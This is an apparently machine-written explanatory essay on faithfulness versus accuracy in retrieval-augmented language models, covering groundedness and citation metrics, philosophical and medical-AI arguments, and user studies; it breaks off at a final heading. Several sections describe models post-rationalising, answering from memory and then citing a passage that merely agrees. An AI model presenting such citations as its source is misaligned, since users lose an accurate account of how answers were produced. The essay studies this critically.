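# Faithfulness versus answer accuracy: whether users need language models to ground their answers in the given context or only to be right

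## What separates a correct answer from a grounded one

Many people use large language models to answer questions about particular documents, such as a contract, meeting minutes or web pages from a search. A good answer can be true, and it can follow from the documents. Often it does both, so the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a user uploads a document and asks a question about it, and the model answers correctly but would have given the same answer with a different document or with none. If the user has lost nothing, developers can concentrate on making models right more often and on letting them take in more text at once. If the user has lost something, developers should also work on making models use the documents they receive, and on ways to check whether they did. L-CiteEval, a benchmark for tasks with long documents, argues that accuracy alone is not a sufficient test.

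### Memory and context

Training adjusts the numbers in a model, called parameters, and leaves a good deal of factual information in them. This is why a model can name the capital of Germany without a document. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge, or memory for short. A user cannot inspect it to see where a fact came from, and it contains nothing about events after training ended.

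The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It must hold the question, the instructions and any documents the user adds. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) could safely fit only five 100-word passages, alongside their instructions and worked examples, into a window of about 4,000 tokens. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used a model with a window of 128,000 tokens.

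Even a large context window cannot hold the whole web, so retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) runs a search first. A retrieval program fetches the passages that seem most relevant to the question, and the model receives them with the question and is meant to answer from them. *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as answers that rest on retrieved evidence "rather than only the LLM parametric memory". The model can still draw on that memory, which holds what it learned in training. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025), which studies summaries and descriptions of tables, attributes ungrounded statements to patterns from training that interfere with the material in the context.

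### Five answers about one committee

Answer accuracy is whether the answer matches the truth or, in a test, the reference answer that stands in for the truth. Groundedness is whether the given context supports what the answer states. Citation correctness is whether the cited passage supports the statement attached to it. Citation faithfulness also requires that the passage helped to cause the statement, a condition that Wallat and colleagues state formally.

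Suppose a user asks how many members a committee has. The true number is 14. A current document lists 14 members, and an outdated one lists 12. The model has one of these documents in its context window and cites it.

| Answer | Document in the context | Origin of the number | Accurate | Grounded | Citation correct | Citation faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | current | the document | yes | yes | yes | yes |
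| 14 | out of date | memory | yes | no | no | no |
| 12 | out of date | the document | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | current | a guess | no | no | no | no |
| 14 | current | memory | yes | yes | yes | no |

If an out-of-date document says a committee has 12 members when it now has 14, the answer 12 is fully grounded but wrong. A user who opens the citation will find 12 there, because the error is in the document. The answer 14 is correct, but it leaves the user with a worse idea of what the document says. Someone putting out chairs for the committee needs 14, while someone checking the document for errors needs to see 12, because the answer 14 would hide the error.

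Duong and colleagues give a medical example of an ungrounded statement that they class as factual. The input is a table about a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough and pneumonia, whose treatment is listed only as "antibiotics". The model writes that he is given amoxicillin. They label this factual because doctors commonly prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia. The label seems generous, since the table does not show which antibiotic he received. The statement is probably true, but a reader who has only the model's sentence cannot distinguish it from a fact in the record.

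The hardest case is a 14 that the model produces from memory but cites to the current document. Its wording and citation are identical to those of a 14 taken from the document, so no reader can tell the two apart by checking them. Wallat and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of Germany. A model can read "Berlin" in a document and cite that document, or it can produce "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalisation. They conjecture that judging faithfulness requires evidence about how the model produced the answer as well as the text itself, since the outputs are identical.

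The literature uses the word "faithfulness" for both groundedness and causal use, which makes results hard to compare. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in older work on text generation, a faithful output is one that the input supports, while in work on reasoning, a faithful explanation is one that reflects how the model reached its prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses only the second sense and separates it from plausibility, because a fluent and persuasive explanation can misdescribe the computation behind it. Yet *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) describes one of its faithfulness metrics as a measure of whether explanations are rooted in the context. Even Filice and colleagues, whose formal definition concerns only support, at one point describe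 the problem as deciding whether the model used the content. Readers who see a "faithfulness score" of 95 percent therefore have to check which sense the researchers measured. In most RAG evaluations it will be groundedness, so a post-rationalised answer can get full marks.

### How researchers score groundedness

The usual procedure is simple. A program splits the answer into separate claims, checks each claim against the context, and reports the share of claims that have support:

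groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a page in the documentation of a toolkit for testing RAG systems, defines faithfulness with this formula. An influential early version is *FActScore* (2023), which breaks long texts into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checks them against a chosen source of knowledge. It splits the text because a single sentence may be only partly supported.

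Two kinds of checker are common. An entailment model is a classifier, often a fairly small one, that decides whether a passage implies a statement. A model judge is a large language model instructed to make the same decision, usually at greater cost. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a variant of the score that uses a trained classifier, Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open.

The resulting score depends on assumptions that do not always hold. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the earlier metric, lists three: support is never debatable, every fact has equal weight, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Equal weight can mislead badly. Suppose a user asks only for the committee's size, and the answer also gives its meeting place, its founding year and the name of its chair. If the context supports everything except the size,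 the answer still scores 0.75. When the context includes both of the conflicting committee documents, it supports both 12 and 14, so the score cannot distinguish between them. The score also measures precision but not recall, as *FActScore* acknowledges, so a model can raise it by writing less or by declining to answer.

Filice and colleagues define an answer as faithful if the passages support it, but the shortcut they use to label their test data brings accuracy back into this measure of groundedness. They count an answer as faithful if a strong model judges it equivalent to the reference answer and the passages support that reference. They reason that a factual question has one correct answer, so the passages cannot support any other. That is sensible when the passages are reliable, but it assumes that an answer cannot be both grounded and wrong. A model that correctly read 12 in the out-of-date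 document would count as unfaithful.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation scores compare each sentence with the passages it cites. ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues built for answers with citations, uses two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage alone does not support the statement and the other cited passages support it just as well. If a statement lacks full support, all its citations score zero.

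Suppose a model writes three sentences about the committee. It writes that the committee has 14 members and cites the current membership list, which supports this. It writes that the committee meets every month and cites both the membership list and the rules of procedure, but only the rules mention meetings. It writes that the chair serves for two years and cites the rules, which don't mention the chair's term. The citations fully support two of the three sentences, so citation recall is 2/3. Only two of the four citations support their sentences, the list for the committee's size and the rules for its meetings, so citation precision is 2/4. Many papers, among them *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), also report the harmonic mean of the two, called citation F1, which here is about 0.57.

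An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that citation quality can fall sharply while accuracy hardly changes. They gave ChatGPT ambiguous factual questions, either with five retrieved passages or with no documents. When it had no documents, a retrieval program attached the best-matching passage to each statement after the answer was finished. The answers contained 40.4 percent of the reference answers with passages and 38.3 percent without, but citation recall dropped from 73.6 to 26.7 percent. Newer models would produce different figures. Even without documents, 26.7 percent of the statements had citations that the checker accepted, although the model had never seen the cited passages. Citation scores therefore detect post-rationalisation only when the attached passage does not support the statement.

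Researchers also disagree about what a model should do when it can give the right answer but the documents do not support it. DeCLaRe Lab's *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* describes a model that is asked where Barack Obama was born and given three documents, which cover his date of birth, his mother's age and his later move to Indonesia. The model answers that he was born in Hawaii on 4 August 1961 and cites the document with the date. The answer is true, but no document mentions Hawaii, so the lab concludes that the model should have refused. Its metric, Trust-Score, therefore gives no credit for correct claims that the documents do not support, and rewards refusals when the documents are insufficient. The lab adds that ALCE's definition of groundedness would have passed the answer. This looks mistaken, since a passage with only the date does not imply the whole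 sentence and citation recall would be zero. The real difference between the two benchmarks is that ALCE's separate score for correctness would reward the mention of Hawaii.

### Trust, warranted trust and reliance

These measures all describe the answer, but whether groundedness matters to users also depends on what people do with answers. Trusting an answer can mean several things. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as a belief that a model will keep to some contract, together with a willingness to be vulnerable if it does not, and insists that any discussion of trust should name the contract. In the committee example there are at least two possible contracts: that the answer will be right, and that it will come from the user's document. A model that produces 14 from memory and cites the current document keeps the first but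 breaks the second.

On their account, trust is warranted if the model's actual trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of a polished interface, which well-funded systems tend to have along with a good model, but which does not make the predictions any better. If the interface produces the trust, making the model worse would leave the trust unchanged, so the trust is unwarranted. Researchers could test for this by measuring trust, secretly degrading or improving the model, and measuring trust again. A citation could have the same effect as a polished interface. If a link beside a number reassures users equally whether the number is right or wrong, the trust it produces is unwarranted even when the number is right. Users are not misled in those cases, which is why *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that appropriate trust need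 not be warranted.

Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A person may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is best, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports a common definition under which reliance is appropriate when people agree with the system where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance by asking people for their own answer, showing them the advice, and then asking for a final answer. If the correct answer is 14, someone who starts with 12, sees 14 and switches has relied on the system correctly, while someone who starts with 14, sees 10 and keeps their answer has correctly relied on themselves. The measure excludes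 cases where someone starts with 14 and is then shown 14, because they can't show whether the person relied on the advice.

Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for these measurements. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. They also found little agreement on which objective measure to use. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so the results may not carry over to lawyers or doctors.

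Three claims about showing users the basis of an answer are easily confused. The first is that it raises trust, which an experiment can establish by comparing people who see sources with people who don't. The second is that it makes trust better placed, which requires people to become more willing to accept right answers, or less willing to accept wrong ones, without an equal loss on the other side. Sources that make people equally more confident in right and wrong answers raise trust without making it better placed. The third is that users need the basis, which requires evidence that they are worse off without it even when the answers are right. For example, a user might have to defend the number 14 to a colleague who has the old list.

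## Whether the basis of an answer matters when the answer is right

A user who asks how many members the committee has, and is correctly told 14, may still want the answer to be grounded in the document for four reasons. The user can't see that 14 is right and may want something to check it against. If the model was right by luck, it may be wrong when the document changes. The user may have to justify the number to somebody else. And the question may have been about what the document says, in which case an answer has to be grounded in it to be right.

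All four have met objections, some very old. Most of the recent argument comes from medicine, where philosophers have asked whether doctors should use programs that diagnose well but can't explain their diagnoses. Those programs mostly classify scans and patient records, so the arguments need some adapting before they apply to a model that answers questions about a text.

### The road to Larisa

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates argues that a man who has never been to the town of Larisa but has a correct opinion about which road to take will guide travellers there as well as a man who knows the way. Meno objects that a man with knowledge will always find the way, while a man with right opinion will only sometimes find it. Socrates replies that someone with the right opinion will be right for as long as he holds it, and Meno then wonders why people prize knowledge more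 highly. By the same reasoning, a model's correct answer of 14 lets a user put the right number of chairs in a room, whether the model recalled the number or read it in the document.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes how the philosopher Linda Zagzebski illustrated the problem with coffee. A good cup from a reliable machine is worth no more than an equally good cup from an unreliable one. People value the machine's reliability because it tends to produce good coffee, so that reliability adds nothing to a cup that is already good. Jonathan Kvanvig and others call this the swamping problem, because the value of a true belief swamps any value that its reliable source might have added. Applied to language models, the argument is that groundedness is valuable only as a means to accuracy, so it adds nothing to an answer that is already accurate.

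Zagzebski still thinks knowledge is worth more than true belief. She is arguing against reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief from a reliable process. In her view, knowing must include the way a person reached the belief, much as people judge an act partly by its motive. Other philosophers locate the extra value in the credit a person earns for getting something right. Neither idea gives the user of a language model much reason to care how the model arrived at an answer of 14, because the user earns little credit for reading it off a screen either way.

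A better reply is to challenge the premise about means. J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argue that anyone who accepts it should also accept its mirror image, that a means to a further good adds nothing if that good is already absent. Grounding would then be worthless in every answer, true or false. Other philosophers dispute their reasoning, but for users the puzzle arises simply because the swamping argument concerns the value of an answer that everyone already knows to be true, whereas users have to decide what to do with an answer before they know whether it is true. Unlike a coffee drinker, who can taste whether the cup is good, a reader can't tell whether the number 14 is right by looking at it.

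Reliability also matters for the next answer. A reliable coffee machine that has made one good cup will probably make another, and some reliabilists think this is why knowledge is worth more than true belief alone. Kvanvig (2010) objects in *The Swamping Problem Redux* that this reply depends on regularities that merely happen to hold, rather than on the nature of knowledge. That may be a fair objection to a definition, but it matters little to a user with forty more questions about the same document, who mainly wants to know whether the regularity will hold.

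### Right by luck

In the *Meno*, Socrates answers that a true opinion is as useful as knowledge while a person holds it, but it lasts only if they work out why it is true, which turns it into knowledge. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor, which ran away unless their owners tied them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a road to Larisa that at first seems to lead the wrong way. A traveller who has only a true opinion about the route may lose confidence at that point and not keep going as someone who knows the road would.

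A language model can give the right answer without using the document the user supplied. Suppose a committee has 14 members, and a user uploads the membership list and asks how many there are. A model that reads the list and a model that answers from memory will both say 14, so no accuracy test on that list can separate them. If a fifteenth member joins the next month and the user uploads the new list, the first model answers 15 and the second still answers 14. The second model was right the first time only because the committee had not changed since the model was trained.

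One could object that this stretches the word "luck". A model that gives Berlin as the capital of Germany from memory is right for a good reason and will very probably still be right next year. Where facts do change, developers can test models on edited documents, and the failures will show up as ordinary errors. On this view, the argument is only a reason to want accuracy over a wider range of cases.

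Much of that is correct, but it implies that a model must use the document to stay right, and most users can't run such tests on their own contracts. The argument from luck is a stronger reason for them to prefer models that use documents than to want citations, because a post-rationalised citation to last month's list would have looked faultless.

### A track record in place of reasons

The best-known argument for valuing accuracy over explanation comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who wrote about medical AI in 2019. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard retell his examples in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century while its mechanism was still uncertain. London also thinks that plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred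 radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

So London puts testing above explanation. If a less accurate program misses more disease, patients are harmed so that their doctors can understand it. He considers a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect a benefit that makes up for this harm. In an earlier essay, *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he complained that professionals overrate their own judgement and undervalue statistical methods.

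Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer computational reliabilism as a theory of knowledge that fits this view. On this theory, a doctor can have good reason to believe a program's result without knowing how the program works, as long as it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They base reliability on a good track record together with tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks on whether a result is an artefact of the model, and expert judgement.

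Durán and Jongsma also argue against explanations. To make an opaque program transparent, engineers add another program that shows which variables led to the result. The user then needs a reason to believe the second program, which is opaque too. Citations have only part of this problem. The same opaque process writes the answer and the citation, so the citation can't establish that the passage caused the answer. But it can lead the user to a passage they can read without knowing anything about the model. The regress is therefore a problem for citation faithfulness but not for citation correctness. Even then, the user ends up trusting the membership list. A lecture on a University of Cambridge website makes the general point that "trust is needed precisely because all guarantees are incomplete".

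A track record also has to come from the task at hand. London would limit each program to the uses for which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as doctors may prescribe a drug for particular conditions. That is feasible for a program that looks for one eye disease in photographs of the retina. It is much harder for an assistant that takes any question about any document, because a benchmark score of 95 percent covers only the benchmark's questions, and nobody has tested the assistant on a given user's contract.

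Even the right record can go out of date. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a program that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and in doubtful cases the program correctly gives them a more serious diagnosis. Five years later the factory has closed, but the program still does this, and some patients have surgery they did not need. A doctor who could see that the address had decided the diagnosis might have caught the error. But Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment, a view closer to London's remedy than to a demand for reasons.

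Hatherley and colleagues reply to London with an argument that, like his, is based on patients' health. A program's accuracy helps patients only if doctors act on its results, and doctors sometimes reject good advice. They do so more often when they are experts in the field, have seen the program make a mistake, or find it opaque. Suppose that doctors on their own are right in 80 percent of cases. An opaque program is right in 95 percent, but doctors follow it in only a random half of cases, so their patients get the right diagnosis 87.5 percent of the time. If doctors always follow a more transparent program that is right in 90 percent of cases, more patients get the right diagnosis.

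The figures are invented, and Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a less accurate program may sometimes produce better results. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who doubts that interpretable models have to be less accurate. There is even less sign of a trade-off between citations and accuracy. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the answers ChatGPT wrote from retrieved passages had better citations and were also slightly more accurate.

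On this defence, explanations are valuable because they get doctors to follow good advice. But a reassuring explanation may do that as well as a true one, and it will also lead doctors to follow bad advice.

### What a check is worth

In a talk called *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the goal should be for people to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the untrustworthy, not to trust more. She mentions the savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their money. *O'Neill 1*, an account of her research written for the REF, Britain's national assessment of universities, quotes her as saying that this requires, among other things, some sense of others' "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters".

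A track record is evidence about a model as a whole. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the user knows that about one answer in twenty is wrong but not which one, and so has no reason to trust one answer more than another. A source passage beside each answer gives the user a way to check the answers individually and find the wrong one.

Whether it is worth looking at the passage depends on the numbers. Let p be the probability that an answer is accurate, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, d the chance that a check catches an error, and c the cost of the check. Ignoring false alarms, in which the user rejects a right answer, a check pays when

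(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose a wrong answer costs $1,000, a check catches 80 percent of errors, and checking takes $5 worth of the user's time. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000, or $40, which is more than it costs. If the model is right 99.5 percent of the time, a check saves an average of $4, which is $1 less than it costs. The break-even point is an accuracy of 99.375 percent. The table keeps d at 0.8 and varies the rest.

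| Accuracy | Loss from an error | Cost of a check | Average saving | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $1,000 | $50 | $40 | no |
| 95% | $1,000 | $5 | $40 | yes |
| 99.5% | $1,000 | $5 | $4 | no |
| 99.5% | $10,000 | $5 | $40 | yes |
| 99.5% | $1,000 | $1 | $4 | yes |

The argument from checking therefore weakens as models improve, unless the stakes rise or checks get cheaper. The stakes may well rise, since people are likely to use a model for more important work once it has given them good results. Citations can make checks cheaper. A user who has to search a long document for the committee's size might spend $50 worth of time, which is more than the check is worth even if the model is only 95 percent accurate. A link to the right line could cut that to $5.

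The other two quantities are easy to misjudge. Checking an answer against the document rarely exposes an error in the document, so d is close to zero for such errors. People also act on the accuracy they believe a model has. Véliz and colleagues warn of automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable such systems are. A user who thinks a 95 percent model is right 99.5 percent of the time will skip checks that would have saved a net $35 each. A citation that nobody opens may add to the complacency.

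The other three reasons for wanting a basis do not weaken as the error rate, 1 − p, falls. A model that is right 99.5 percent of the time on current documents may do much worse on new ones if it isn't reading them. Professionals have to justify their claims even when the claims are right. And for a question about a document, nobody can calculate p without first deciding that the document determines the answer.

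A check that costs one user more than it saves them can still be worthwhile for a group. Suppose that 100 other people would act on the same wrong answer, and that one report in ten gets the error corrected in time. At 99.5 percent accuracy, a $5 check then saves the others $40 on average (0.005 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 × $1,000), on top of the checker's own $4. The checker still loses a dollar, so people with other motives, such as journalists or competitors, will probably do the checking. The rest benefit from visible sources that they never open. This can work for a search assistant that gives many people the same answer, but it does little for someone asking about a private contract, because nobody else will see the answer.

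### Answering to other people

When a judge wants to know about a contract, a lawyer who says that a program is right 99.5 percent of the time has told the judge only about the program.

In *Data over dialogue*, a doctoral thesis on AI and the doctor-patient relationship, Hatherley (2023) applies this argument to medicine. A doctor who relies on an opaque program can't test its recommendation against her own knowledge, so she can only accept or reject it. She then often can't tell a patient why one treatment is more likely to help than another, or why this patient in particular risks complications after surgery. Hatherley expects some patients to doubt such a doctor's competence. Véliz and colleagues add that a program's recommendation of chemotherapy may reflect a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. A patient can't question that judgement without seeing the grounds for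 the recommendation.

London's aspirin example is a fair objection. Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, and Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors also operate MRI scanners without being able to fully explain how they work. Doctors remain responsible for how they use them. But a doctor who prescribes aspirin can point to trials of the drug and to the patient's symptoms without knowing how the drug works.

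Durán and Jongsma concede that a reliable result justifies a belief but does not by itself justify an action. Their example is a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups would say they were putting safety first.

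In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they add that doctors should at least be able to judge whether a program's output is reasonable and understand the input data and its quality. When the input is a document, meeting that minimum requires reading the relevant passage. A review by Blackman (2025) also treats the doctor's involvement as important, finding a compelling case against opaque programs that act autonomously but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

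A lawyer does not need to know how the model works. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes why a reasoner reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. A supporting clause justifies a claim about the contract whether or not the model used it, so a lawyer can defend the claim with a post-rationalised citation. The argument that users must answer to others therefore supports citation correctness, but on its own it gives little support to citation faithfulness.

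The same distinction helps with a dispute about explanations that engineers add to a medical program afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues object that these explanations only approximate the program's reasoning and often give doctors little reason to accept the result. For example, a highlighted area on a breast scan doesn't show why the patient is at high risk. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximations can make teams of doctors and programs more accurate and can help doctors justify their decisions. A quoted clause avoids much of this trouble because the lawyer can read it and check whether it supports the claim.

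The lawyer does have one reason to care how the model found the clause. A model that produces an answer and then attaches a supporting passage may leave out a clause that contradicts the answer, and the opposing lawyer may find it. A careful lawyer would look for contrary clauses anyway, but then the citation saves less work than it seemed to.

### Questions about the document

Some questions have no right answer apart from the document. A user may ask what notice period a contract sets, what a witness said in a statement, or whether an old membership list contains mistakes. If the list shows 12 members, 12 is the accurate answer to a question about how many it shows.

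A defender of accuracy can reply that groundedness no longer matters to the argument, because the user wants an accurate answer to a question that happens to be about a document, and a more accurate model will get it right. This is sound, but it changes what developers have to measure. A benchmark that marks answers against facts about the world would mark 12 as an error, so a test of accuracy on these questions has to test groundedness.

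A user may not need citation faithfulness. If a model correctly quotes a famous statute from memory, a user who asked what the statute says has lost nothing. But a model can quote from memory only texts that were in its training data. It can hardly state the notice period in a private contract it has not read except by guessing, so accurate answers about private documents nearly always come from using the document.

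Sometimes the user wants to know where to look in a document more than what the answer is. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews with pathologists, some of whom only wanted a program to point out suspicious areas of an image. One said that it didn't have to be very accurate, because the pathologist would look at the area anyway. Similarly, a lawyer who asks an assistant to find the termination clause needs a link to it more than a perfect paraphrase. A slightly wrong paraphrase does little harm if the lawyer can go straight to the clause instead of having to search for it.

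A user's wording often doesn't make clear whether the question is about the document or about the world. Someone who uploads a list of committee members and asks how many members the committee has could want the number on the list or the current number. If the two differ, giving only one will mislead some of the people who ask. A model could serve all of them by answering that the list has 12 members but the committee now has 14, but only if it keeps what is in the document separate from what it learned in training.

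## What people say they want and what they check in practice

Users may not want to see the basis of an answer, even if there are arguments for showing it to them. Researchers have asked people directly, in surveys and long group discussions, and have studied which answers people vote for and what they write back to an assistant. Much of the survey evidence predates today's chat assistants and concerns programs that make decisions about people, such as who gets a vaccine.

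### Accuracy first, when people have to choose

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about twenty uses of AI and rated how important it was that each be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 out of 5 overall, 5 for parole reviews, 3 for political news and 2 for organising pictures. Larger, nationally representative samples gave averages of 3.70 in the United States and 3.68 in Britain (3 means "moderately important").

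Accuracy made little difference to these ratings. In another study, 261 people rated how much they cared about explanations from programs that were right between 60 and 90 percent of the time. They cared slightly less when the programs were more accurate, but the average rating stayed above 3.7. Going from 60 to 90 percent accuracy removes three quarters of the errors, which reduces the average benefit of checking by the same proportion. If people wanted explanations mainly to catch errors, their ratings should have fallen further. They may want explanations for other reasons, or they may not have thought about error rates in this way.

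In two more studies, with 112 and 1,344 participants, people used a slider to choose between accuracy and explainability. One end stood for a program that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable", and the other end for the reverse. The averages were −0.36 and −0.32, where zero was the midpoint and negative numbers favoured accuracy. The published test statistics imply that both averages were about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. The lean towards accuracy was therefore clear but modest, and individual answers varied widely.

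When the stakes were high, people rated explanations as more important, but they also moved further towards accuracy on the slider that traded accuracy against explanation. That shift was extremely small in the larger study. The two results are compatible, since someone with more to lose can want more of both and still give up the explanation first.

The slider may have led people to favor accuracy more than they would in a real choice. A completely accurate program makes no errors for an explanation to expose, and a program that is "not at all accurate" is useless no matter how good its explanations are. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have led people to value it more.

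### Two juries and four decisions

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries, which give people days to think rather than the few minutes a survey allows. The juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors heard expert witnesses, discussed four uses of AI and voted on which of three systems to adopt for each use. An expert system was less accurate than human experts but fully explained its reasoning. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was as accurate as the experts and could show which factors mattered but not how. A deep learning system was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation.

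| Use | Expert system: least accurate, full explanation | Random forest: expert accuracy, partial explanation | Deep learning: most accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The most accurate system won 86 and 92 percent of the votes in the two health cases, but only 25 and 22 percent in the other two. One juror compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order of the balls. In recruitment, jurors doubted there was a single best candidate and thought rejected applicants could use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, they doubted a program could make such a complicated judgement without a human involved, and wanted people to be able to spot bias and challenge a decision.

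Much of the contrast seems to depend on what someone can do with an explanation. A rejected applicant can use one to rewrite a CV, but a patient having a stroke needs treatment. The few jurors who chose partial explanations in the health cases said an explanation might help a patient avoid another stroke.

The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the health cases they included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other cases they were recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the system rather than be judged by it. Testimony from a rejected applicant or a defendant might have moved the votes even further towards explanation.

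Doctors may see the health cases differently. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88 percent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, though the choice didn't involve giving up any accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues also note that physicians are often accountable for their decisions and may want to explain a recommendation to a patient. A lawyer who has to defend a claim about a contract is in much the same position.

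### From decisions to answers

These results apply only partly to chat assistants. The researchers told participants how accurate each program was. But someone who asks an assistant about a contract doesn't know whether the answer is right, which is a large part of why a source is useful. Participants also had to give up accuracy to get an explanation, while showing a source doesn't have to make an answer less accurate.

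The explanations were different too. They described how a program had reached its decision, so the closest equivalent in a chat assistant is an account of what produced the answer. If people will give up such an account for better decisions, they may not care much whether a cited passage caused a correct answer. But we can't infer much from this about whether they want a supporting passage they can read and judge for themselves.

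Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 responses to PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The survey asked people to describe, in two to five sentences, how a language model should behave. A researcher recorded which values each response mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of responses, more than twice as often as any other value. Interpretability came up in 19 percent.

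Most of the people in the 19 percent wanted answers that were concise or easy to understand, and only some wanted the model to be open about its methods or sources. But some of the people who asked for truthfulness also wanted the model to "always cite its sources" or to use only reliable ones. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report a separate count of requests for sources, so their figures can't show how many people want grounded answers.

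The responses averaged 40 words, and people who didn't mention sources may have taken them for granted rather than rejected them. The coding was also uncertain, since two people coding the same sample agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

People who ask for truthful answers can't always recognise them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations, in which users had compared answers from different models. Of the 12 responses that made factual claims, nine had at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the answer with the most errors.

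### Votes for answers with citations

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected votes on a much larger scale, with about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes in seven weeks. On their website, a user asks two anonymous assistants a question and can then vote for the better answer. Nearly all of the assistants can search the web.

To find out which features went with winning, they used a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a strength s for each assistant from its wins and losses. Adding a feature x, such as the number of cited sources, gives

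P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β × (x_A − x_B)))

A positive β means that answers with more of the feature win more often than expected from the assistants' strengths. The number of citations had a β of 0.209.

For about 800 conversations, they also used a program to split each answer into claims and fetch the cited pages, and a language model to judge whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong assistants, a lead of one unit on the normalised scale in supporting citations would raise the chance of winning from 50 to 57.2 percent, and the same lead in irrelevant citations would raise it to 56.7 percent. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

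Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. That may be too strong, because their evidence is correlational. An answer with many badly placed citations may also be longer or draw on a wider search, and users may have liked it for that. For some citations counted as irrelevant, the answer drew an inference from the page or departed from it slightly. The study found no effect from contradictions, but this doesn't prove that users ignore them, since 800 conversations may contain too few to show an effect. Still, if most voters had opened the links, answers with irrelevant citations would probably have received fewer votes.

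In another comparison by Miroyan and colleagues, users of a general chat site compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without. Neither version showed citations. The overall vote was close, with 143 votes for the search version, 156 for the other and 245 ties, but users preferred the search version on factual questions. The researchers think users liked its more precise figures, dates and names. Access to documents can therefore make an answer more attractive even to people who never see a source, though the votes don't measure whether the extra details were right.

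### Researchers with access to the sources

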